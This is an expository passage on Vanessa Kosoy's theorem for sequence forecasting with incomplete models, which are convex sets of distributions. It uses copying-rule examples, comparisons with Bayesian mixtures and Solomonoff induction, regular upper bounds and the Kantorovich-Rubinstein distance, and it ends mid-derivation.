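# Forecasting with incomplete models: Vanessa Kosoy's dominant forecaster

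## Why a forecaster needs partial hypotheses

Sequence prediction is the problem of forecasting each observation in a series from the ones before it. In its simplest version, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) takes as the basic problem of inductive learning, the observations are bits and the forecaster repeatedly gives a probability for the next one. In the usual theory, the forecaster has a set of hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every possible future. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy proved a theorem about partial hypotheses, which fix only some features of the observations. Given a countable list of them (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), her forecaster learns every true one, even when none of them describes the observations completely.

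The usual theory has no comparable guarantee, and an example with only two hypotheses is enough to show the gap.

### Forecasting with complete models

The observation sequence is the endless series of observations that the forecaster sees one at a time. The theory assumes that this sequence is drawn from a true environment, which is a probability distribution over whole sequences. If the observations are bits, the distribution is determined by the probability $P(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$, for each finite string $x$. If the environment is a fair coin, every string of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. These probabilities also determine the forecasts, since the probability that a 1 comes next after $x$ is $P(x1)/P(x)$.

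A complete model is a single distribution of this kind, proposed as a guess at the true environment. A Bayesian forecaster takes a list of complete models $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ and gives each a positive prior weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1. It forecasts with the weighted average, or mixture, $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. After an observation, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

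The average contains the term $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, so it can never be smaller than that term. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes this property, multiplicative dominance, as a guarantee that the evidence never favors a model on the list over the mixture by more than a bounded factor. Suppose a forecaster loses $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever it gave probability $p$ to what then happened, so that a forecast of 1/2 loses one bit. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of model $i$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits. A model with prior weight 1/8 can therefore beat the mixture by at most three bits on a sequence of any length.

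How useful this is depends on whether the true environment is on the list. In the realizable setting it is, and the forecaster does very well. The classic result is the merging theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves. If two forecasters watch the same observations, and every event with probability zero for the first also has probability zero for the second, then, with probability 1 according to the second, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event, however remote or elaborate.

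The theorem applies when the second forecaster is the true environment and the first is a mixture that includes it, because by multiplicative dominance any event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the true environment. In the long run, the Bayesian forecaster therefore predicts as well as someone who knew the true environment from the start.

When the condition about events of probability zero fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the forecasts will converge. QuantEcon simulates two observers who initially put the probability of heads at 0.11 and 0.89, and who watch a coin whose actual probability of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, the distance between their forecasts has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23. The theorem does not cover this run, because both observers spread their belief continuously over all possible biases and so give the exact value 0.65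 probability zero. Another theorem explains their agreement. In other cases where the condition fails, the distance stays at its maximum of 1 forever.

In the unrealizable setting, the forecaster assumes nothing about the environment, so the sequence may be arbitrary. It only tries to do almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes the trade-off in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Prediction with expert advice, a popular approach of this sort, does almost as well as the best of the given experts in any environment. Solomonoff's predictor, a mixture over computable hypotheses, competes with every other predictor, but only when the environment has a computable distribution. The loss bound above holds on every sequence, so it is already a guarantee of the unrealizable type, and it looks like a decent fallback for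 a forecaster whose list lacks the true hypothesis.

### A copying rule that the mixture never learns

Suppose bits arrive in pairs. The second bit of each pair copies the first, and the first bit follows no rule that the forecaster knows. A sensible forecaster would give up on predicting the first bits and become nearly certain about the second ones.

Give a Bayesian forecaster two complete models, with equal prior weights:

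- Hypothesis A: the first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and the second copies it.
- Hypothesis B: the first bit of each pair is 1, and the second is a fair coin toss.

Let the actual sequence be all ones, so that the copying rule holds in every pair. Both models give the pair 11 probability 1/2. Under A the uncertainty is all in the first bit, and under B it is all in the second. A finished pair therefore leaves the weights exactly where they were. Within the pair, though, they move:

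| Moment | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 |
| After the first bit, a 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |
| After the second bit, a 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first 1 raises the weight of B, which gave it probability 1. The only model that contains the copying rule therefore drops to a third of the weight just before the rule applies. The second 1 brings it back to a half, and the next pair repeats the cycle. Even after a million pairs that all follow the rule, the mixture still gives the correct second bit probability 2/3.

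A different prior does not help much. If A starts with weight $w$, the same calculation gives the second bit probability $1/(2-w)$ in every pair, which is about 0.53 for $w = 0.1$ and about 0.91 for $w = 0.9$. This probability never changes, no matter how many times the second bit has copied the first.

None of this contradicts the guarantees of the previous section. Both models assign probability $2^{-n}$ to the first $n$ pairs of ones, so the mixture assigns probability zero to the endless sequence of ones, whose true probability is 1. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem therefore does not apply, and the total variation distance between forecast and truth is 1 at every step.

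The loss bound still holds, which is the more worrying part, because the total loss doesn't show that half of the bits were perfectly predictable. In each pair the mixture loses $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits on the first bit and $\log_2(3/2) \approx 0.585$ bits on the second. That adds up to exactly one bit, the same as hypotheses A and B each lose. So the mixture ties with the best hypothesis on its list, as required in the unrealizable setting, because it makes up on the first bits, where B helps, for what it wastes on the second.

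The problem is that hypothesis A combines a true claim (the second bit copies the first) with a false one (the first bit is fair). A complete model has to give every bit a probability, so it must make some claim about the first bit, and Bayes' rule then scores the two claims together.

One could add a hypothesis C, under which every bit is 1. Even if C starts with only 1% of the weight and A and B split the rest equally, C holds over 90% after ten pairs, and the forecast for the second bit reaches about 0.98. But C succeeds only because it also predicts the first bits correctly. A different stream of first bits would require a different complete model, and there are uncountably many such streams, so no countable list can include a model for each.

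A better repair is to score A and B only on the second bits. A predicted each of these correctly and with certainty, while B gave each value probability 1/2, so after ten pairs the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. But someone would have to tell the forecaster to ignore what A implies about the first bits, which amounts to replacing A with the copying rule alone. Many distributions obey that rule, so it is an incomplete model, which is a set of distributions rather than a single one.

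### Hutter's question about Solomonoff's predictor

A much longer list of models might solve the problem that arises with two. The predictor that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s uses such a list. It mixes roughly everything that a computer program can generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. If the true environment is computable, the predictor converges to it. On a computable sequence, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the total number of prediction errors is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. A short program generates the sequence of all ones, so the predictor makes few errors on it. The predictor also succeeds in some environments that are not on its list, such as a coin with an incomputable bias, because the list contains coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to that value.

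Copied bits are harder to predict when the bits they copy are incomputable, because then no program generates the whole sequence. Hutter listed this case as an open problem. He remarked that every child would soon notice the copying, but "it is unknown whether Solomonoff works or fails in this situation." Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the answer depends on a technical choice that had not affected earlier results.

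They also explained why the question is less esoteric than it looks. Imagine a stream of images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label. The rule that maps an image to its label may well be fairly simple, but there is much less reason to think that the images come from a simple source, or even a computable one. Predicting only the labels is another form of the copied-bit problem.

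$M(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$. Some of these programs print $x$ and then halt or run forever without printing more, so $M(x)$ is larger than $M(x0) + M(x1)$. In effect, Solomonoff's predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. The normalized version divides $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ by their sum, so that the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1.

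Without normalization the predictor can fail. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of copied bits on which its probability for the correct second bit does not converge to 1:

1. Pick a number $n$, start from the empty string, and run all programs in parallel, so that the estimates of $M$ rise towards their true values.
2. Whenever the estimate for one of the two continuations passes $2^{-n}$, extend the string by the opposite bit. Each extension leaves at least $2^{-n}$ of weight behind, so the process has to stop.
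3. It stops at a string $z$ whose two continuations together weigh at most $2^{1-n}$. The string $z$ itself weighs far more, at least on the order of $1/n^2$, because the number $n$ suffices to describe the procedure that produces it. For large $n$, then, nearly all the weight at $z$ belongs to programs that print nothing further.
4. Join suitable strings of this kind end to end and write every bit twice. Again and again, just when a copy is due, at least a fixed fraction of the weight is missing.

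Unlike the mixture stuck at 2/3, which gives the missing third to the wrong bit, this predictor gives its missing probability to neither bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct copy stays above some positive constant, so one can still use the predictor to guess the bit.

They proved a positive result for the normalized predictor. Suppose a computable rule, after each history, either names the next bit or abstains, and is right every time it names one. The normalized predictor's probability for the named bits then converges to 1, whatever happens at the other positions. The proof bounds the weight of the programs that print the past correctly and then the wrong bit. Cutting off each such program's output at its first departure from the rule turns it into a program with a single finite output. The total weight of single-output programs is the same, up to a constant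 factor, for the string with the wrong bit as for the string with the right one. Along any infinite sequence, that weight becomes negligible relative to $M$, so the wrong bit's share converges to 0.

The claim that the weight becomes negligible came from an unpublished proof, which the 2011 paper cites as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of it. By analysing the problem as a game between two players, they proved that the squared errors on the bits that a computable pattern fixes have a finite sum. The errors therefore converge to zero, and this result doesn't depend on the private proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also showed that for some patterns the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that this sum might be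 finite, with a bound that depends on the pattern's complexity.

So a rich enough mixture can learn partial rules, at least if they are computable and deterministic. The 2011 theorem doesn't cover random rules, such as one under which the second bit copies the first nine times in ten, and the 2011 paper lists them as an open question. Kusum answers it for a variant of Solomonoff's predictor that has access to a special oracle. Kosoy used the partial rules themselves as the hypotheses, and these can be random as well as deterministic.

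### Environments more complex than their observer

Kosoy posted the first version of her paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, in May 2017 and the last revision in May 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate, announced the paper in June 2018 in a post titled *New paper*. MIRI classed it as work on naturalized induction, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The motive MIRI gave was that incomplete models let an agent make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself.

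Classical Bayesian inference works poorly in such environments. Suppose an opponent can compute the forecaster's probabilities. The opponent sets the first bit of each pair to whichever value the forecaster considers less likely, then repeats it as the second bit. If the forecaster is a Bayesian mixture, it gives each first bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $n$ pairs a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If a model on the list described the opponent correctly, that probability would never fall below the model's prior weight, so no such model is on the list. Adding models does not help, because the opponent responds to the new mixture. Yet the second bit of each pair is completely predictable from the first.

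Hutter met the same obstacle with AIXI, his ideal decision-making agent built on Solomonoff's predictor. When two AIXIs play against each other, each is part of the other's environment. But AIXI is incomputable, so neither player's environment belongs to the class of computable environments that both mix over. Hutter called this the grain of truth problem and suspected that it arises for most classes of environments, perhaps all, because the Bayesian agent for a class does not seem to belong to that class.

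Kosoy's setting lies between the realizable and unrealizable settings. She assumes that the true environment satisfies some of the hypotheses on the list, but not that these hypotheses determine it, either individually or together. She built the forecaster by adapting logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

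## Incomplete models as sets of probability distributions

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) treats all the distributions that obey the copying rule as one hypothesis. An incomplete model is a convex set $M$ of probability distributions over observation sequences. Convex means that if $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are in $M$, so is every mixture $p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2$ with $p$ between 0 and 1. The model is true when the true environment is in $M$.

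The probability distributions over sequences of two bits can be drawn as a tetrahedron. Each distribution assigns probabilities to the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, which sum to 1, and each corner of the tetrahedron corresponds to one outcome. A complete model is a single point in it. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, a forum essay that proposed incomplete models for decision-making agents, gives the example of a rule that the two bits differ. The distributions that obey this rule form the edge between 01 and 10, and those that obey the copying rule form the opposite edge, between 00 and 11.

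At most one complete model can be true, since the environment is a single point, but several incomplete models can be true at once because they can overlap. For example, the rule that the first bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7 describes one part of the tetrahedron. The distribution that gives 11 probability 0.8 and 00 probability 0.2 lies both in that part and on the copying edge. If it is the true environment, both rules hold, and a good forecaster should learn both.

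### Probability and Knightian uncertainty

Each distribution in the set assigns a probability to every event, but the model doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions themselves. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, and Kosoy describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of Knightian and ordinary probabilistic uncertainty. An incomplete model gives an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

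Suppose a fair coin determines where the next bit comes from. On heads, the bit is the result of another fair toss. On tails, a stranger picks it by any method. The heads case contributes 1/2 × 1/2 to the probability of a 1, and the tails case contributes 1/2 times something between 0 and 1, so the total is between 1/4 and 3/4. Getting exactly 1/2 by assuming that the stranger is equally likely to pick either bit would add a claim about the stranger that might be false.

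*Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* describes how to write incomplete models as computer programs. The program computes each observation from the history, fair coin tosses, and bits from an oracle. The oracle's bits, which the essay calls "Knightian coin flips", can be anything. Each setting of these bits gives one distribution over observations, and the incomplete model contains all of these distributions and their mixtures. A short program can therefore define a set of uncountably many environments, including some that no program could generate, so a simple hypothesis can be true of an environment far more complex than the forecaster.

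The part of the environment that the model leaves open can depend on the forecasts, because Kosoy allows an adversary to choose the true environment from the set in response to them.

### Why convexity costs nothing

Suppose we know only that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. The set of these two distributions is not convex. To make it convex, we have to add every mixture of the two. A mixture picks 0.8 or 0.2 at random before the first toss and uses that probability for every toss.

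Sampling from a mixture means drawing one of the two coins at random and using it for every toss, so any event that has probability 1 under both coins also has probability 1 under every mixture of them. A forecaster that succeeds with probability 1 against each coin therefore also succeeds with probability 1 against the mixtures. Kosoy remarks that the theorem still applies if one starts from any set of distributions and replaces it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

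Including the mixtures makes the hypothesis weaker. An even mixture gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads, which is wrong for both coins, and a forecaster that forecast 50% forever would still agree with the convex set. Adding each coin to the list as a complete model of its own fixes this, because the forecaster must then learn whichever of these models is true, as well as the convex set that contains both.

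The extra members also make no difference to decisions under minimax regret, the rule that *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* adopts. Regret is the gap between what an option earns on average and what the best option would have earned, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose someone calls a single toss and wins a point for a correct call. Calling heads has regret 0 if the coin favours heads, and regret 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it favours tails. Choosing the call at random has regret 0.3 with either coin, so it is the better option by this rule. An even mixture of the coins gives both options zero regret, so including it changes neither maximum. The largest regret is always reached at an extreme point of the set, a member that is not a mixture of other members.

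### Odd numbers, a noisy sensor and a stage magician

The copying rule applies only to every second bit. If one only wanted to predict the next observation, an existing method called sleeping experts would handle this, since each expert gives forecasts in some rounds and none in the others. Kosoy gives two examples that do not fit this pattern, because the rule in each applies in every round but never gives a full forecast.

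In the first example, each observation is a number from 0 to 3, and the model is that the next number is odd. So 0 and 2 have probability zero, and 1 and 3 can split the probability in any proportion.

In the second, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires all three probabilities to be at least 0.1. This describes a process seen through a noisy sensor, which 30% of the time outputs one of the three values uniformly at random and otherwise shows the real state. If $q_i$ is the probability that the process is in state $i$, the sensor shows $i$ with probability

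$$p_i = 0.7\,q_i + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.7\,q_i + 0.1,$$

which is never less than 0.1. The converse holds as well. For any probabilities of at least 0.1 each, the numbers $q_i = (p_i - 0.1)/0.7$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so some process would produce them. Readings with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for instance, fit a process with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The model therefore captures the sensor's noise exactly and makes no claim at all about the process behind it. No value can have a probability above 0.8, even if the process never changes state.

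Suppose a stage magician tosses coins and may swap one trick coin for another between tosses. This is a good test of the idea because he can do what he likes with part of the sequence. Before every toss, ten friends each state a probability of heads. One of them, Ana, has worked out what he does on the odd-numbered tosses, and another, Ben, has worked out what he does on the even-numbered ones. Nobody knows which friends to trust, or on which tosses.

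A Bayesian might turn each friend into two complete models. One uses the friend's probabilities on odd tosses and 50% on even tosses, and the other does the reverse. But the 50% can cost a model weight, like the fair first bit in hypothesis A. Suppose that every even toss lands heads, as Ben predicts with certainty, and that the odd tosses land heads 60% of the time, as Ana correctly states. Suppose, too, that after twenty tosses six of the ten odd ones have come up heads. Compared with a forecast of 50%, Ben's model has gained a factor of 2 on each even toss, while Ana's has gained a factor of 1.2 on each odd head and 0.8 on each odd tail. From equal weights, the odds between them are now

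$$\frac{2^{10}}{1.2^6 \times 0.8^4} \approx 837 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of Ben's. Of the two, the mixture now follows Ben's model almost entirely, and so it forecasts about 50% on the odd tosses, even though Ana had the right number all along.

Combining the friends would avoid this. There are 100 ways to choose one of the ten friends for the odd tosses and one for the even tosses, and choosing Ana for the odd and Ben for the even gives a correct complete model. But if the magician used separate tricks for three groups of tosses, there would be 1,000 combinations. And if none of the friends understands the even tosses, no combination is correct, and Ana's knowledge may be lost again.

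Incomplete models don't need the 50% filler. Ana's model for the odd tosses is the set of all distributions under which each odd toss has the probability she states, given the tosses so far. It is true whatever the magician does on the even tosses, even if he listens to the forecast before he picks his coin. Twenty such sets, two for each friend, cover every possible division of knowledge between odd and even tosses.

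### Updating the set on a history

After some observations, the forecaster has a distribution over the sequences that begin with those observations. To compare this forecast with an incomplete model, we need to update the model on the same observations. The basic idea is to condition each distribution in the model separately and collect the results.

Take the coins with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 again, and now suppose that the weight $w$ on the first coin is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A member with weight $w$ gives heads a probability of $0.8w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.6w$, so the range for the first toss is 0.35 to 0.65. If the toss lands heads, Bayes' rule changes the member's weight to

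$$w' = \frac{0.8\,w}{0.2 + 0.6\,w}.$$

The smallest weight rises from 0.25 to 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57, and the largest from 0.75 to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. The same calculation gives the ranges after other histories:

| Tosses so far | Weight on the first coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| One head | 0.57 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
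| Two heads | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Five heads | 0.997 to 0.9997 | 0.798 to 0.800 |
| One tail | 0.08 to 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.46 |

In the run of heads, the range narrows because the members' predictions converge. The update treats all the remaining members equally, however well they predicted the data. The member with weight 0.25 assigned the first head a probability of only 0.35, and the one with weight 0.75 assigned it 0.65, but both remain in the set. A member drops out only if it assigned the observed history probability zero.

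So more tosses don't always narrow the range. If the weight could be anything from 0 to 1, the set would include one distribution that gives the first coin probability 1 and another that gives the second coin probability 1. No number of tosses would change those probabilities, so the range for the next toss would stay at 0.2 to 0.8.

Updating in this way can make decisions inconsistent. An agent that maximizes expected utility can update after each observation and then choose its best action. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* points out that under minimax regret, by contrast, the plan that is best at the outset can differ from the one chosen after an update. The essay avoids this inconsistency by having the agent fix its entire policy in advance. Forecasting doesn't have this problem, because the theorem only concerns whether each forecast is close to the updated set.

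### Regular upper bounds

If the observations come from a finite set, one conditions a distribution on a history $y$ by keeping only the sequences that begin with $y$ and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. But if the observations are continuous, such as exact temperatures, each reading may have probability zero, which makes this rescaling impossible. Probability theory then defines the conditional distributions for all histories together, and only up to exceptions with total probability zero. Each distribution in an incomplete model can have its own exceptions, so it is not obvious how to define the updated set at a given history.

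Kosoy avoids the question by asking only for sets that are large enough. For histories of a given length, a regular upper bound assigns a set of distributions $N(y)$ to each history $y$, subject to three conditions:

1. **Closed graph.** If histories $y_1, y_2, \dots$ approach $y$, and distributions taken from $N(y_1), N(y_2), \dots$ approach $\mu$, then $\mu$ belongs to $N(y)$.
2. **Convex values.** Each set $N(y)$ is convex.
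3. **Coverage.** For every member $\mu$ of the model, and for almost every history $y$ that $\mu$ can produce, $\mu$ conditioned on $y$ belongs to $N(y)$.

The proof of the theorem uses all of them. It constructs bets that, if the model is true, make money on average against any forecast too far from the updated set.

Coverage ensures that if the true environment is a member of the model, its updated version lies in $N(y)$ with probability 1. A bet that is profitable under every distribution in $N(y)$ is then also profitable under the true one. Coverage can only require membership in $N(y)$ for almost every $y$, because conditional distributions are themselves uniquely determined only up to a set of $y$ with probability zero.

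Convexity ensures that such a bet exists. Suppose that $N(y)$ contained only the two coins, without their mixtures, and that the forecast for heads was 0.5, which disagrees with both coins. A bet on heads at that price gains 0.3 on average with the first coin and loses 0.3 with the second, and a bet on tails does the opposite. No bet on a single toss has a positive average gain with both coins. When the set is closed and convex, the Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that for any forecast outside it, there is a bet with a positive average gain under every member of the set.

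The closed graph makes each $N(y)$ a closed set, so some member is nearest to the forecast, and the distance between the forecast and the set is well behaved. It also lets Kosoy choose a bet for every history measurably, meaning that the bets vary regularly enough with the history for their expected winnings to be defined.

The conditions allow $N(y)$ to be larger than necessary. In the coin example after one head, the weights from 0.57 to 0.92 satisfy them, and so do the weights from 0.5 to 1. The weights from 0.6 to 0.9 do not, because they leave out the updated versions of some members. Even the set of all distributions satisfies the conditions, though convergence to it is trivial. Using too large a set weakens the theorem but keeps it true, whereas a set that is too small could exclude the true distribution and make the bets fail.

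The best choice is the smallest regular upper bound, because a forecast that converges to a smaller set also converges to any larger one. When there are only finitely many possible histories of each length, Kosoy proves that a smallest one exists and gives a formula for it:

$$N(y) = \overline{\{\mu \text{ conditioned on } y \;:\; \mu \in M,\ \mu(y) > 0\}}.$$

The bar stands for closure, which adds any missing limit points. For example, if the original weights lay strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, the closure would add the two endpoints after the update.

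The formula does not need to take a convex hull, because conditioning keeps a convex set convex. In the coin model, the two extreme members have weights of about 0.571 and 0.923 on the first coin after a head, and the point halfway between is 0.747. For the updated set to be convex, some member of the original set must update to 0.747. An even mixture of the two extremes does not, because the member that gave heads the higher probability counts for more after the update. Giving the other member 65% of the mixture corrects for this exactly. That mixture starts with a weight of 0.425 on the first coin, and a head moves it to 0.34/0.455, which is 0.747. Kosoy's proof makes the same adjustment for any two members and any point between them.

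### Continuous observations and partial rules

For continuous observations, we can approach an exact reading through narrower and narrower ranges. If a thermometer shows 20.5 degrees, we can condition on a reading within 0.1 of that, then within 0.01, then within 0.001. Each range usually has positive probability, so the conditional distribution exists, and we can check whether these distributions converge as the range shrinks.

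*Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, a forum version of the theorem, makes this the definition of updating. It collects the limits for all members of the model, then takes the convex hull and the closure. The limit may not exist at some readings, but the Lebesgue differentiation theorem shows that, for each member, it exists and is correct at almost every reading. This argument requires observations to be points in Euclidean space, such as lists of measurements. In Kosoy's paper, the construction is one example of a regular upper bound, and the theorem itself covers much more general observation spaces.

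Requiring a closed graph can make a model less informative. For example, suppose the next bit is 0 if a reading is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Readings of 0.49, 0.499 and so on are all followed by a 0, so the set at exactly 0.5 must include the forecast that a 0 is certain. It must also include the forecast that a 1 is certain, because a reading of 0.5 is followed by a 1, and by convexity it includes every forecast in between. The regular upper bound therefore doesn't restrict the next bit at all at that reading. This does no harm if the reading is never exactly 0.5, but an environment could produce 0.5 repeatedly.

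Kosoy therefore adds a continuity requirement in another example, which covers rules that fix only some of the conditional probabilities. Such a rule gives the distribution of the next observation, as a function of the history, at each time on a list. At all other times anything may happen. The copying rule, including its nine-times-in-ten version, and Ana's model of the odd tosses both have this form. The distribution must vary continuously with the history. If the observation space is finite, every such rule meets this requirement, because different histories of the same length can't be arbitrarily close to each other. If the readings are continuous, the requirement excludes the sudden switch at 0.5, but it still allows the probability of a 1 to climb steeply from 0 to 1 between readings of 0.49 and 0.51.

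For these rules, a simple regular upper bound $N(y)$ contains every distribution that begins with the history $y$ and obeys the rule at all later times on the list, even if $y$ itself broke the rule. Under the copying rule, no member of the model can produce the history 01, so the smallest regular upper bound assigns it the empty set. $N$ instead assigns it all the distributions that begin with 01 and copy correctly from then on. If the rule is true, such a history has probability zero, and the theorem holds with either bound.

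## The convergence theorem and the distance it uses

Kosoy's theorem is about the gap between a forecast and an updated incomplete model. Here $x_{:n}$ is the first $n$ observations of a sequence $x$, and $F_n(x_{:n})$ is the forecast made after them. The regular upper bound $M_n(x_{:n})$ stands in for the incomplete model $M$ updated on the same observations. The distance between distributions, $d^{\,n}_{KR}$, may be defined differently at each step $n$.

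**Theorem 1.** Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a countable set of incomplete models and, for each $M$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and each $n$, let $M_n$ be a regular upper bound for $M$ on histories of length $n$. There is a forecaster $F$ such that for every $M \in \mathcal{H}$, every $\mu \in M$ and $\mu$-almost every sequence $x$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d^{\,n}_{KR}\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\, M_n(x_{:n})\big) = 0.$$

The distance from a forecast to a set is the distance to the set's nearest member. So the forecast has to approach the model, but it can stay far from the true environment. If the model is that the next number is odd, a forecast that puts all its probability on 1 and a forecast that puts it all on 3 are both at distance zero from the model.

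### One forecaster for the whole list

Theorem 1 gives a single forecaster that works for every model on the list and every member of each model, and a model usually has uncountably many members. The theorem would be trivial if the forecaster could depend on the true environment $\mu$. The forecaster could then use $\mu$'s own conditional distributions, which lie in $M_n(x_{:n})$ with probability 1 because regular upper bounds are large enough to contain them.

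"Almost every" allows a set of exceptions with probability zero under $\mu$. Suppose the model is that the second bit of each pair copies the first bit nine times in ten. The set of sequences in which the second bit always copies the first has probability zero under every member of this model, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

If the environment satisfies several models on the list, the forecasts converge to all of them along the same sequence, with probability 1. For each model, the set of sequences on which convergence fails has probability zero, and because there are only countably many models, the union of these sets also has probability zero.

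### Environments that react to the forecasts

The theorem covers every member of $M$, so an adversary may pick the environment. Kosoy notes that the adversary's choice may even depend on the forecasts. This needs no extra proof because the forecaster is a fixed rule. The history determines the forecast, so a response to the forecast is also a response to the history. Together, the forecaster and the adversary's way of responding define one distribution over sequences, and the theorem applies if that distribution is in $M$.

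Such an opponent limits what any forecaster can learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a sequence $z$ built against a given predictor by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is deterministic, so someone who knew how it was built would make no errors, but the predictor's expected number of errors is at least half the number of bits.

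We can also build $z$ against the forecaster of Theorem 1. As with the Bayesian mixture, the complete model that is certain of $z$ can't be on the list. If it were, the forecast probability of the correct next bit would have to approach 1 (under the distance described below), which $z$ is built to prevent. But the forecaster still learns every incomplete model on its list that $z$ satisfies.

### The Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance

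To compare two distributions, we need a distance $\rho$ between sequences, under which sequences that agree for a long time are close. Let $f$ be a function that assigns a number to each sequence, like a contract whose payout depends on what happens. Kosoy measures its size, written $\|f\|_\rho$, by adding its largest absolute value to its steepest slope. The steepest slope is the smallest number $L$ such that the values of $f$ on two sequences a distance $r$ apart never differ by more than $Lr$.

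The Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the expected payout of a contract of size at most 1:

$$d_{KR}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{\|f\|_\rho\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\big).$$

Such a contract can't pay very different amounts on two sequences that are close together. The usual definition of the distance differs slightly, but the two are strongly equivalent, meaning that each distance is at most a constant multiple of the other. The usual version is also called the Wasserstein-1 distance or the earth mover's distance. The last name comes from picturing probability as soil, where moving an amount $p$ over a distance $r$ takes $pr$ units of work. Turning one distribution into the other takes at least $d_{KR}$ units of work, because the payout of a contract with slope at most 1 changes by at most $r$ over a distance $r$.

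As an example, take two forecasts that are each certain of one sequence, where the two sequences are a distance $r$ apart. The best contract pays $a$ on one sequence and $-a$ on the other. Its slope is $2a/r$, so its size is $a + 2a/r$, and setting this to 1 gives $a = r/(2+r)$. The forecasts disagree about its expected payout by $2a$, so

$$d_{KR} = \frac{2r}{2+r}.$$

This is 2/3 when $r = 1$, and close to $r$ when $r$ is small.

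### Why the distance must change at each step

Suppose the same $\rho$ applied at every step, for instance the metric that puts two sequences $2^{-m}$ apart if they agree on exactly the first $m$ observations. After $n$ observations, all sequences that are still possible agree on those $n$, so they lie within $2^{-n}$ of each other. Any two forecasts consistent with the history are then also within $2^{-n}$ of each other, whatever they predict about later observations.

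Consider two forecasts for a sequence of bits, one certain that all the remaining bits are 1 and the other certain that they are all 0. They could hardly disagree more, but under the fixed distance the disagreement fades:

| Observations so far | Fixed distance | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.667 |

Kosoy points out that the same thing happens with any fixed $\rho$. As the history grows, all forecasts consistent with it converge to the distribution that is certain of the actual sequence. With a fixed $\rho$, Theorem 1 would therefore be true of every forecaster, including one that is always certain of the wrong next bit.

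The remedy is to use a new distance $\rho_n$ at each step. Number the observations from 0, so that after $n$ of them the next one is number $n$. For the copied bits, Kosoy sets

$$\rho_n(x,x') = 2^{\,n-m},$$

where $m$ is the number of the first observation on which $x$ and $x'$ differ. Two sequences with the same history are a distance 1 apart if they differ on the next observation, 1/2 if they first differ on the one after that, then 1/4, and so on. Each later observation counts half as much as the one before it. The last column of the table uses this distance, and there the disagreement stays at 2/3.

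When all observations come from the same space, the rescaling is needed mostly because Kosoy's forecasts are distributions over the whole sequence, including the observations already made. If the forecasts covered only future observations, one fixed distance between futures would be enough.

### How far ahead the forecasts must be reliable

A small distance guarantees accuracy in the near future first. Take an event that depends only on the next $k$ observations. If it happens in one sequence and not in another with the same history, the two must differ somewhere in those $k$ observations, so they are at least $2^{-(k-1)}$ apart. A contract that pays 1/2 if the event happens and −1/2 if it doesn't therefore has size at most $1/2 + 2^{k-1}$. If two forecasts are a distance $d$ apart, their probabilities for the event differ by at most

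$$\left(\tfrac12 + 2^{k-1}\right)d.$$

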